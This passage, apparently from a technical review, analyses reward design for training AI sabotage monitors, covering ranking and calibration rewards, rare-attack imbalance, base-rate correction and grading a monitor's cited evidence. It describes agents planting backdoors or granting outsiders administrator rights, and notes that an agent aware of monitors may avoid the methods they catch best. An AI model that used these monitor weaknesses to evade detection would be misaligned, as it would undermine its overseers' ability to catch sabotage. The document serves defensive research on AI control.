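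This formula is unsuitable for a monitor with yes-or-no labels because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose the monitor reads two trajectories, knows that exactly one is sabotage, and is 70% sure which. If it ranks them wrongly, it earns 0 whatever scores it gave. The distance penalty applies only when the ranking is right, and scores of 1 and 0 then match the labels perfectly, so the monitor does best by always answering 1 and 0. Applying the penalty to wrong rankings too would barely help, because the penalty grows only linearly for large errors. The best scores would still be about 0.98 and 0.02. If the developer also replaced the distance penalty with the Brier penalty, the best scores would be 0.7 and 0.3.

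The original penalty also needs a cap. Under the formula, an error of 99 points on one translation makes $\psi$ about 9.7, so if $\beta$ is above about 0.10, the model would earn less reward for the right order than for the wrong one.

A deployed monitor reads one trajectory at a time, and most contain no attack. So it is safer during training to have the monitor score each trajectory in a separate rollout and let the training code form the pairs. Separate rollouts also avoid putting two long transcripts into one prompt.

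### Whether pairs beat single labels

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, claim that training on pairs lowers the FPR at a fixed TPR. Their model, PRISM, is a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a mathematical solution. They trained it with supervised learning. For a correct step with score $s^+$ and an incorrect one with score $s^-$, both following the same earlier steps, the loss is

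$$-\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive class here is a *correct* step, so a false positive is an error that the model accepts. For a monitor, the equivalent is a missed attack.

The proof assumes that pairwise training, compared with training on single labels, raises the scores of correct steps by $\delta$ and lowers those of incorrect steps by the same amount. Raising the threshold by $\delta$ then keeps the TPR the same and leaves the incorrect steps $2\delta$ lower relative to it, so fewer of them pass. The reasoning is valid, but it in effect assumes that pairwise training separates the classes better. The plot that Agrawal and colleagues cite in support shows only the scores of incorrect steps.

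Their measurements do not hold the TPR fixed either. In a monitor's terms, PRISM caught 52.9% of the incorrect steps, up from 30.7% for the model it started from, but it also flagged 12.7% of the correct ones, up from 4.6%. If the scores of correct steps had risen as the proof assumes, fewer of them would have fallen below the same threshold. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lower scores for correct and incorrect steps alike. PRISM also had a better trade-off across thresholds than the original model, which is stronger evidence of a real gain. However, it had also trained on extra data arranged from easy to hard.

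Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair that the model currently puts in the wrong order, because such pairs tend to make training unstable. For a monitor, this is a drawback: the discarded pairs are the ones where an attack scores below benign work, and the monitor needs to learn from those.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse when pairs should help. They study reward models, which predict how good a response to a prompt is, and compare two kinds of supervised training. One fits the rating of each response, and the other fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. They write the true rating of response $a$ to prompt $x$ as

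$$f(x,a) + b(x),$$

where $b$ depends only on the prompt. The model can learn $f$ but may be unable to represent $b$. Taking differences cancels $b$, so it can no longer distort what the model learns about the responses.

However, differences can contain less information than absolute ratings. If nearly all the responses to a prompt are equally good, comparing them teaches the model little, while their absolute ratings still help it learn what a good response looks like. Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better for linear models. In their simulation, absolute ratings led to better choices when $b$ was zero, and comparisons did better once $b$ was large.

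They also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its responses, using 800 prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, pairs did significantly better for all three reward models. With 512, pairs cut the quality lost from choosing a worse response by between 9.7% and 24.0%. Monitor datasets have far fewer examples per task. Kucukkurt and Elasky assembled about nine matched trajectories per task, so these results are weak grounds for expecting pairs to help a monitor.

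### Pairs from the same task and random pairs

For a monitor, $b(x)$ would be how suspicious a task looks regardless of what the agent did. Working on access permissions, for example, looks more suspicious than editing documentation. The choice of pairs determines whether the monitor can use this difference as a shortcut.

When attacks and benign trajectories are paired at random, a monitor can score well by recognizing the task instead of judging the agent's conduct. Suppose three-quarters of the attacks but only a quarter of the benign trajectories come from tasks involving permissions. A monitor that gives those tasks a high score and all others a low one has an AUROC of 0.75. If both trajectories in each pair came from the same task, every comparison would be a tie, and the monitor would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

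Pairs from the same task allow a different mistake, because the reward never compares scores across tasks.

| Task | Sabotage score | Benign score |
|---|---|---|
| Changing permissions | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Editing documentation | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both same-task pairs are in the right order, so the monitor gets the full reward. But any threshold low enough to catch the attack on the documentation also flags the benign work on permissions. Including comparisons across tasks reveals the problem, because the benign work scores 0.7 and the attack scores 0.5, so the AUROC is only 0.75. Lee and colleagues can ignore $b$ because they only measure choices among responses to the same prompt, but a monitor usually applies one threshold to every task.

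Using both kinds of pair addresses both problems, because same-task pairs reward the monitor for reading what the agent did and random pairs keep scores comparable between tasks. Neither kind removes traces of how the developer produced the data, such as the "cmd" argument, and a monitor could use these traces to rank every pair correctly. Agrawal and colleagues similarly warn that artificially altered steps can contain superficial clues, while incorrect steps taken from unrelated problems are often too easy to be useful.

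### Scores that drift

Dividing all six scores in the first example by ten would leave every reward unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 the monitor would flag nothing instead of A and C. PRISM's loss doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores either, because adding a constant to both leaves $s^+ - s^-$ unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues regard this level as irrelevant for training an agent, where only differences between scores matter, but it strongly affects what a monitor with a threshold flags.

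A model can rank trajectories well and still be poorly calibrated. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on five mixes of successful and failed trajectories. On one agent's trajectories, the AUROC stayed between 0.778 and 0.805, while the calibration error ranged from 0.080 to 0.349. They used SFT on single labels, so these figures don't measure the effect of a ranking reward, but they do show that AUROC is a poor guide to whether scores work as probabilities.

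One solution is to add a calibration penalty to the ranking reward:

$$R = R_{\text{rank}} - \lambda\,(q-y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much calibration counts. The two terms need not conflict. If the rest of the batch has calibrated scores and the ranking term gives both classes equal total weight, the true probability is the best-paid score under each of them. The class weights should apply only to the ranking term, because weighting the Brier penalty as well would change the probability it rewards.

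The developer can instead correct the scores after training by fitting an increasing curve from scores to probabilities on held-out trajectories. The curve needs at least a temperature and an offset, because a temperature alone cannot undo a shift of the whole scale. A developer who only wants to limit the FPR can skip the probabilities and set the threshold from the scores of held-out benign trajectories, but must set it again after every further round of training.

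## Rewards when sabotage is rare in the data

The batch in the ranking example had two attacks among six trajectories, a far higher share than most real agent data would contain. At a base rate of 1%, a random batch of 32 trajectories contains no attack about 72% of the time, so most updates would teach the monitor only about benign work. Harmful steps can also be rare within a trajectory. An agent might plant a backdoor in one of 40 steps and work on the user's task in the rest.

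### Why silence is hard to unlearn

If a monitor gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, flagging maximizes its expected reward only when the probability of sabotage is at least 0.5. If 1% of the data is sabotage, reaching that probability takes evidence at least 99 times as common in sabotage as in benign work.

GRPO may also fail to correct a monitor that almost never flags attacks, because the monitor learns nothing from an attack that every rollout labels benign. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) started from a model that rarely flagged failures and trained it to judge from a coding agent's trajectory whether the agent solved its task. Before training, the 30-billion-parameter model marked only 68 of 43,445 test runs as failed, although 14,704 had failed, and 51 of those 68 verdicts were correct. If it were equally likely to flag every failed run, only about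 3% of groups of eight rollouts on failed runs would contain a correct verdict.

Training began with SFT on about 10,000 annotated runs, followed by GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. In the table, a failed run is the positive class.

| Verifier | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| After SFT | 66% | 62% | 33% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 78% | 64% | 15% |
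| Passes every run | 66% | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model did worse than one that passes every run because many of its answers did not follow the required format. After SFT, the model caught 62% of the failures, but its accuracy was no better than passing every run would achieve. After GRPO, it raised fewer than half as many false alarms and caught only slightly more failures. On one of the three task sources, the final model's accuracy was still only 62%, compared with 68% for passing every run.

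### Scoring every step of a run

For Scout, the step-by-step verifier from Rahman and colleagues, the imbalance is among the steps within trajectories. Its 1,904 training trajectories come from a released set of 2,416. About 45% of the trajectories in that set contain a mistake, but only 6,994 of their 74,739 steps (9%) are wrong.

To test how well models locate mistakes, the team built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from 1,423 real runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Annotators read each run and recorded the first step that went wrong, or −1 if none did. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run had failed and 0.73 on where, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators saw suggestions from language models and were asked to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may still have led them to miss some of the mistakes that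 the models miss.

Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout does not flag and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps that it flags. The table compares possible rewards on a 40-step run with 3 wrong steps.

| Scout's output | Step accuracy | All steps match | Average of $R_c$ and $R_i$ | Product $R_c R_i$ | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every step correct | 92.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
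| Catches 1, wrongly flags 15 | 57.5% | 0 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Catches 2, wrongly flags 4 | 87.5% | 0 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Catches 3, wrongly flags none | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marks every step wrong | 7.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

Step accuracy gives a higher score to flagging nothing than to the output that catches two of the three mistakes. Rahman and colleagues also rejected a reward for getting every step right, because it gives almost no signal on long runs. If Scout judged each step independently and got 90% of them right, it would get all 40 right in only about 1.5% of rollouts. In about 94% of groups of four rollouts, none would receive a reward.

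They rejected the average of the two recalls because marking every step correct already earns 0.5. This would do no harm if every rollout in a group earned 0.5, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But an early attempt that catches one mistake and raises 15 false alarms earns only 0.46. If other rollouts in the group flag nothing, training would push Scout away from flagging before it had learned to flag well. Under the product of the two recalls, the same attempt earns 0.20 and flagging nothing earns 0.

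The product alone would still give no signal in a group where no rollout catches a real mistake. The team therefore added a term for the verdict on the whole run:

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. On a failed run, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the product. On a correct run, $R_i$ has no meaning because there are no wrong steps, so $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if Scout marks every step correct and 0 if it flags any. An output with no readable verdict earns 0.

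Suppose three rollouts on a failed run flag nothing and the fourth flags an innocent step. The product is 0 for all four, but the extra term gives the fourth a reward of 0.3, so training on the group teaches Scout to recognize that something went wrong. It also reinforces a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason. If all four rollouts flag nothing, the extra term doesn't help, and Scout needs SFT or some other way to start flagging.

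The rule for correct runs is as important as the product. A model that flagged each step with 50% probability would average a product of 0.25 on failed runs, which is higher than the clumsy attempt's score in the table, but it would get no reward on any correct run where it flagged even one step.

This combination also sets a price for errors on whole trajectories. A false alarm on a correct run loses 1. Silence on a failed run loses $0.3 + 0.7s$, where $s$ is the product that Scout could expect from flagging. By Elkan's formula, flagging pays only when the probability of failure is above

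$$\frac{1}{1.3 + 0.7s}.$$

The threshold is 50% if Scout can locate the mistakes perfectly and 77% if it can't locate them at all. Both are reasonable for debugging, where about half the runs contain an error, but they are far above the 1/21 (about 5%) that a sabotage monitor might need. A developer who used this reward for a sabotage monitor would have to penalize missed attacks much more heavily, especially those the monitor suspects but can't locate.

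Rahman and colleagues tested Scout mainly on 258 held-out coding and computer-use runs, 133 of which had failed. They also kept science tasks out of training to test whether Scout's skill at locating failures transferred to them. They report that it did, and that Scout located failures far better than much larger general-purpose models. On TRAVERSE's software and computer-use runs, none of the six general-purpose models found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of the failed runs but also flagged about 55% of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 32% of the failed runs and flagged 17% of the correct ones.

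The team also used Scout to pick the best of several attempts by an agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chosen attempts succeeded on 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded on 78.0% with Scout and 77.4% with the best alternative, Gemini 3.0 Flash. The first gap is about five of 89 tasks and the second is three of 500. These comparisons use the finished model, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the data, SFT and the rest of GRPO.

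Scout detects mistakes, not sabotage, and an agent that plants a working backdoor may make no mistakes. The team's safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files when the task didn't require it, and 54% of them were in steps labeled correct. A verifier trained on those labels would be rewarded for approving these steps.

Mistakes also cluster, but deliberate sabotage may not. In software tasks, 40.4% of the steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct one, so finding one mistake helps Scout locate the next. A backdoor that takes a single step provides no such clue. It also makes $R_i$ either 0 or 1, so the product is 0 even for a near miss.

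### Resampling and class weights

A developer can change how often attack and benign trajectories appear in training. With 100 attacks among 10,000 trajectories, an even split requires either showing every attack 99 times or discarding 9,800 of the 9,900 benign trajectories. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, warn that repeating examples can produce a classifier with overly specific rules, and that discarding them at random may lose valuable data. In reinforcement learning, the monitor may still learn to recognise those 100 attacks instead of sabotage in general, because the trajectories and labels stay the same even though it writes a new judgement each time.

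SMOTE, a well-known alternative to repetition, creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones that are close together. This works for rows of numbers, but interpolating between two transcripts doesn't produce a transcript. The nearest equivalent for monitors is to have language models write new attacks, as in STRIDE and Gloom, though this adds quirks of its own to the data.

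If the developer discards benign trajectories, the ones that look most like attacks are worth keeping, because the monitor needs them to learn not to flag harmless behaviour. One method in the survey finds Tomek links, which are pairs of examples from opposite classes that are each other's nearest neighbours, and can remove the member from the larger class. In monitor data, this would delete the benign trajectories that look most like attacks. NearMiss-1, which keeps the examples of the larger class that are closest to the rare class, suits a monitor better, although it will also keep attacks mislabelled as benign.

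Hu and Chong instead tried to keep as many different coding issues as possible in the data. For the GRPO stage, they kept all the remaining failed runs, then added successful ones by cycling through the issues until the classes were equal. They leave other class ratios to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether an even split is best.

Class weights multiply the reward on each attack, here by 99, without changing the data. On average this has the same effect as repeating each attack 99 times, but it makes training less stable. Most batches of 32 would contain no attack, and when one did appear, it would have 99 times the usual weight. GRPO can also cancel the weight when it divides by each group's standard deviation. For both reasons, I would try sampling attacks more often before using class weights.

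Balancing the classes also changes how heavily each type of error counts. If the base rate of sabotage in deployment is 1%, training on an even split with equal penalties already makes a missed attack count 99 times as much as a false alarm. Adding a 20 to 1 penalty would raise that ratio to 1,980 to 1.

### Weighting by domain and difficulty

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, adapted GRPO to a related problem, in which one type of task dominates the training data. If a domain makes up a share $p_d$ of the prompts, they multiply its rewards by

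$$w_{\text{dom}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{p_d}\right).$$

They also tried the square of this weight and the plain inverse, $1/p_d$. The logarithm is a much milder correction than the inverse. If a monitor's two classes were treated as domains and 1% of trajectories were attacks, the logarithm would weight each attack about 6.6 times as much as a benign trajectory, while the inverse would weight it 99 times as much.

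Another weight, roughly 1 divided by the share of rollouts that are correct, increases the reward for correct answers to harder prompts. If one rollout in four is correct, its reward rises from 1 to 4. The method then subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would cancel both weights. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 3, and the other three get −1 each. If three of the four are correct, each gets an advantage of only 0.33, and the incorrect one gets −1.

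The difficulty weight can't help a monitor that never flags anything, because a group with no correct rollouts still has equal rewards, however large the weight. The weight could also do harm when labels are wrong. Suppose an attack is mislabeled as benign and a good monitor flags it in three of four rollouts. The training code treats it as a hard benign case and gives the advantage of 3 to the one rollout that missed the attack.

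Zhou and colleagues trained six models on 4,000 examples, with 75% of each training set from one domain and about 8% from each of the other three. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on one model and by 0.3 to 1.7 points on four others, and made almost no difference on the sixth. On the three models where they tested the domain weight alone, it changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points. These results only weakly support frequency weights, though the imbalance was mild compared with data in which 1% of examples are sabotage.

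The analogy between domains and classes is also limited, because giving more weight to sabotage directly favours flagging. Extra weight on a rare domain, such as cloud configuration, makes the monitor learn more from those tasks without favouring either verdict, as long as each domain has the same mix of classes. A developer could reasonably use DISCO's weights for rare kinds of task and handle rare sabotage separately.

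### Correcting scores for the real base rate

Balanced training makes suspicion scores too high for deployment, but the correction is simple. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a trajectory is sabotage equal the odds before anyone reads it, called the prior odds, times the strength of the evidence in it. If only the base rate changes, the evidence is as strong as before. With a training base rate $B_t$, a deployment base rate $B_d$ and a calibrated training score $q$, the corrected score $q'$ satisfies

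$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{B_d/(1-B_d)}{B_t/(1-B_t)}.$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Balanced training data has prior odds of 1 to 1, and a base rate of 1% has prior odds of 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so the probability of sabotage is 1/12, or about 0.08.

| Score after balanced training | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
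| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction doesn't change the order of the trajectories, but it matters a lot to a team that computes its threshold from costs. At a base rate of 1%, a threshold of 1/21 corresponds to a score of about 0.83 on balanced data. A developer who trains on balanced data and tailors the scoring rule to the threshold should therefore concentrate the rule's weight around 0.83. The scale should also be finest near the top, because only two of ten evenly spaced levels lie above 0.83.

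Label errors can make the correction inaccurate. If 10% of attacks are mislabeled as benign, a monitor that is certain of an attack maximizes its expected reward by scoring it 0.9, and the correction would lower that score to 0.08. The developer has to undo the effect of the label errors on the scores before applying the correction.

The team also has to know the base rate in deployment. Having people review the monitor's flags gives a better estimate than using only the share of trajectories flagged. If reviewers confirm 80 attacks and the monitor catches 80% of attacks, there were about 100. An estimate from the flag rate alone is very sensitive to error in the FPR. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, a flag rate of 2.78% implies a base rate of 1%. But an FPR measured on 620 benign trajectories could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and the same flag rate would then fit a base rate of more than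 2% or no sabotage at all.

### When the sabotage itself changes

The correction assumes that attacks are rarer in deployment than in training, but that attacks and benign work otherwise look the same in both. Suppose 45% of the training attacks include a permission change that nobody asked for, compared with 5% of benign trajectories. On balanced data, and with no other evidence, a trajectory with such a change should score 0.9. If weakened tests appear in 1% of attacks and 1% of benign trajectories, a trajectory with weakened tests should score 0.5. At a base rate of 1%, the correction lowers these scores to about 0.08 and 0.01.

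Suppose that agents in deployment sabotage their work differently, and only 5% of attacks involve permissions while half involve weakened tests. Benign work stays the same. A permission change is then no evidence of sabotage, so the true probability of sabotage is 1%. A weakened test is 50 times as common in attacks as in benign work, so the true probability is about 34%. The corrected scores are wrong and in the wrong order. No formula that uses only the score can fix this, because the monitor ranks permission changes above weakened tests.

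This kind of change is likely for sabotage monitors, since nearly all their training attacks come from agents that researchers instructed to misbehave. An agent that sabotages its work without being told to may choose other methods, and an agent that knows what monitors look for may avoid the methods they catch best. If the developer expects a different mix of known attacks, it can help to sample each type in its expected proportion during training. For unknown types, the best available check is to leave whole types of attack out of training and see how the monitor scores them.

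## Rewarding the monitor's reasoning as well as its verdict

A trajectory's label records only whether it is sabotage or benign. A monitor that scores a trajectory 0.9 because it found the backdoor therefore earns the same reward as one that scores it 0.9 because the agent's commit messages were short, and GRPO makes both kinds of reasoning more likely. Relying on short commit messages will fail on later trajectories where they don't coincide with sabotage, and even on this one it directs the reviewer to the wrong part of the trajectory.

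A developer can reduce the problem by grading the monitor's reasoning and including that grade in the reward. Most of the evidence comes from models that compare two responses or check proofs, images and chess moves, so applying it to sabotage monitors requires extrapolation.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often models judge correctly for bad reasons. The models decided which of two responses was better and explained why, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared their critiques with human-written ones. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid solutions.

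The difference arises because a comparison or a sabotage verdict has only two possible answers, which makes it easier to guess than a mathematics problem with a huge number of possible answers. The figures may be somewhat too high, because a judge can have a good reason that the human annotator did not write down.

### Matching a model's reasons to human ones

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, used the reasons people gave for their preferences as a training signal. The data came from HelpSteer3, in which experts compared two responses and explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out repetition and general praise.

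In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred the second response for four reasons, including that the first response never named the game and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second response, but for its emoji and clear labels, which were not among the expert's reasons. The larger o3 counted the characters and matched three of the expert's four reasons.

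To calculate such matches, another model compares every human reason $i$ with every model reason $j$ and gives the pair a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. The program then chooses the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total,

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}.$$

Rationale consistency is $S$ divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over the cases. The one-to-one rule stops a broad remark such as "the second response follows the instructions better" from counting as all four reasons.

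For training, the team used average precision, which also rewards putting the important reasons first:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_k P_k\,m_k.$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that have a match. With four human reasons, a model whose first and third reasons match earns $(1+\tfrac23)/4$, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it earns 0.16. Rewarding early matches would suit a reviewer who reads the reasons in order. However, false reasons after the last match don't lower the score, so a monitor could end every report with a list of speculative accusations. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead used an F1 score, which falls when a critique contains extra points.

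The final reward was $R_{\text{reasons}}$ for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The team trained two models with GRPO and compared this reward with one based only on the verdict. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences between responses, and JudgeBench has harder questions about knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
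| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

During training, both rewards led to nearly the same verdict accuracy. On the new benchmarks, rewarding verdicts alone led to worse results, as one would expect if some of the reasons learned that way were shortcuts that worked only on the training data.

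Rationale consistency was 25% in the untrained model, 21% after training on the verdict alone, and 37% after training with the combined reward. On creative writing, which different people had annotated, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%. The combined reward therefore prevented the decline on an unfamiliar kind of task but barely improved on the untrained model. A monitor trained on the reasons behind one family of attacks could likewise improve little on another.

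Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% after training on verdicts, and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so the verdict still needs its own reward.

### A second model that grades the analysis

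People can grade a model's reasoning after the model writes it, instead of writing reference reasons in advance. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists the problems it finds, and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. If the output had the right format, the first version of the reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's.

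This reward has the same weakness as a reward for sabotage verdicts. If a proof is flawed, the verifier can invent a problem, miss the real one, and still earn full marks for the score. The team therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses on whether the problems existed and justified the score. They used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and multiplied its grade into the reward:

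$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these quality grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. Grades from mathematicians on the final analyses would be much stronger evidence.

The method relies on the observation that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. If a sabotage monitor reports that "step 23 gives an outside account administrator rights", the grader has to read one command and its context instead of the whole trajectory. To get calibrated scores from the formula, a developer would have to replace the absolute distance in the score term with a proper scoring rule.

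### Reasons that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can grade the reasoning instead of a model. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an image fits its description and to show what is wrong if it doesn't. One version explained the fault in words, and a language model compared the explanation with a reference. The other drew a box around the fault, and a program calculated how much that box overlapped with the correct one.

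Training with boxes and training with written explanations worked about equally well on ViVerBench, a test of true-or-false judgements. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.654 before this training, 0.671 after training with boxes, and 0.670 after training with explanations. A second starting model reached 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations. Checking a box took 0.021 milliseconds, compared with about 20 milliseconds for an explanation, and a box leaves less room for persuasive wording. The benchmark tables don't include a model given the same extra training on the true-or-false judgement alone, so it's unclear from them how much the boxes or explanations helped.

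Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, extended rule-based checks to written reasoning. They call the method verifiable process supervision (VPS). Supervised fine-tuning first taught language models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format, stating for each candidate move what it captures, how play might continue and how likely it is to win. A program could then extract these claims and compare them with the output of a chess engine. The reward is a sum,

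$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ grades one type of claim and the weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the types the model still gets wrong. The table shows how often each model found the best move, and how often its chosen move was the one its own analysis rated highest.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: best move | Qwen3-8B: consistent | Llama-8B: best move | Llama-8B: consistent |
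|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21% | 96% | 22% | 98% |
| SFT, then GRPO on moves alone | 53% | 72% | 54% | 31% |
| SFT, then VPS | 54% | 98% | 55% | 99% |

Rewarding only the moves more than doubled accuracy, but the Llama model then contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. VPS kept the accuracy and restored consistency. A smaller experiment on school mathematics had a similar result. SFT followed by a reward for answers alone reached 76.0% accuracy with 66% of the arithmetic steps correct, while VPS reached 76.3% accuracy with 91% of the steps correct.

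In these tasks, better reasoning made almost no difference to the final answers, unlike in the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues. The case for rewarding a monitor's reasoning is therefore stronger if people will read that reasoning than if the developer only wants better scores.

A monitor could also write part of its reasoning in a fixed format that a program can check. If the monitor quotes a command and gives a step number, the program can look for the command at that step. If the monitor claims that the agent never edited the access policy, the program can search the agent's edits. These checks don't require sabotage labels, but they only show whether the claims are true, not whether they are evidence of sabotage.

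### Rewarding the right citation

When researchers instruct an agent to sabotage its task, they already know the harmful aim. They can often find the harmful step too, with a program or a privileged verifier like the one Storf and colleagues used. They can then reward the monitor for citing the right step and naming the right aim.

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses a reward of this kind to train an 8-billion-parameter model that traces failures in systems of several agents. The model names the step with the decisive error and the agent responsible, and, if its format is valid, it earns

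$$\lambda\,r_{\text{step}} + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{agent}}.$$

The step reward follows a bell curve, so citing a nearby step earns partial credit. With a standard deviation of two steps, citing the step next to the right one would earn about 0.88, and citing one five steps away would earn about 0.04. This gives the model a training signal before it can find the exact step. But in sabotage cases, the neighbouring step may be innocent, and a monitor that flags it as sabotage has given a false reason.

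An attack can also have several steps that a monitor could correctly cite, such as the one that creates a backdoor and the one that activates it. *RecordRoute* (2026) accepts any step in a set when it evaluates failure attributions, but the responsible agent and the type of error must also be right. A monitor's reward could likewise give credit for citing any step in a set.

The credit a monitor gets for naming an attack's aim should depend on whether it also identified the step where the attack occurs. If most attacks on cloud configuration aim at administrator access, a monitor could guess that aim without finding the attack. *HalluScope* (2026) trains a model with GRPO to locate and classify false statements about images, and rewards the classification only for passages the model has located correctly.

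The run in which the agent had to add a storage bucket might have 40 steps, with the agent giving an outside account a role with administrator rights at step 23. Rollout A cites step 23, explains that it gives an outsider lasting control, and scores the trajectory 0.9. Rollout B also scores it 0.9, but cites step 9, where the agent repeated a failed deployment, and claims the agent was stealing data. Rollouts C and D find nothing and score it 0.1.

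The score reward is $1-(q-y)^2$, which is the Brier reward plus 1. The evidence grade is 1 if the step and aim are both right and 0 otherwise. The advantages are in brackets.

| Rollout | Score | Evidence | Score reward alone | Plus 0.5 × evidence | Times evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Right | 0.99 (+1.0) | 1.49 (+1.4) | 0.99 (+1.7) |
| B | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.99 (+1.0) | 0.99 (+0.5) | 0 (−0.6) |
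| C and D | 0.1 | None | 0.19 (−1.0) | 0.19 (−0.9) | 0 (−0.6) |

With the score reward alone, training reinforces B's false accusation as strongly as A's correct finding. Adding the evidence grade reinforces A nearly three times as strongly as B. Multiplying by the grade discourages B, but it rewards B no more than C and D, which missed the attack.

Even if all four rollouts had scored 0.9, either version of the evidence reward would still favour the ones that cited step 23.

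### Adding or multiplying the reasoning term

Multiplication changes the score that earns the most. Suppose a trajectory has a probability $p$ of being sabotage, and the monitor expects an average evidence grade of $m$ if it is. If the evidence grade multiplies the reward only on sabotage trajectories, the expected reward for a score of $q$ is

$$p\,m\,\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) + (1-p)\,(1-q^2),$$

which is highest when

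$$\frac{q}{1-q} = m\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

To maximize its expected reward, the monitor should therefore multiply the true odds by $m$. If a trajectory has a 50% chance of being sabotage but the monitor has only a 40% chance of citing the evidence correctly ($m = 0.4$), its best score is 0.29 instead of 0.5. Scores would fall most for attacks the monitor can detect but not explain.

If the evidence grade doesn't depend on the monitor's score, adding it to the reward leaves the best score at $p$. A rollout then gets the same credit for its citation whether it scores the trajectory 0.1 or 0.9. In the worked example, a monitor that cites the backdoor but scores the trajectory 0.1, a common failure in the study by Ben-Levi and colleagues, would get a reward of 0.69. Raising the score to 0.9 would increase the reward to 1.49, so there is still a strong incentive to score accurately.

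Multiplying the ordinary Brier reward by the evidence grade would be a worse mistake. That reward is never above 0, so a false citation, which gets a grade of 0, would turn any penalty into a reward of 0, the highest possible. The worked example prevents this by adding 1 to the Brier reward before multiplying.

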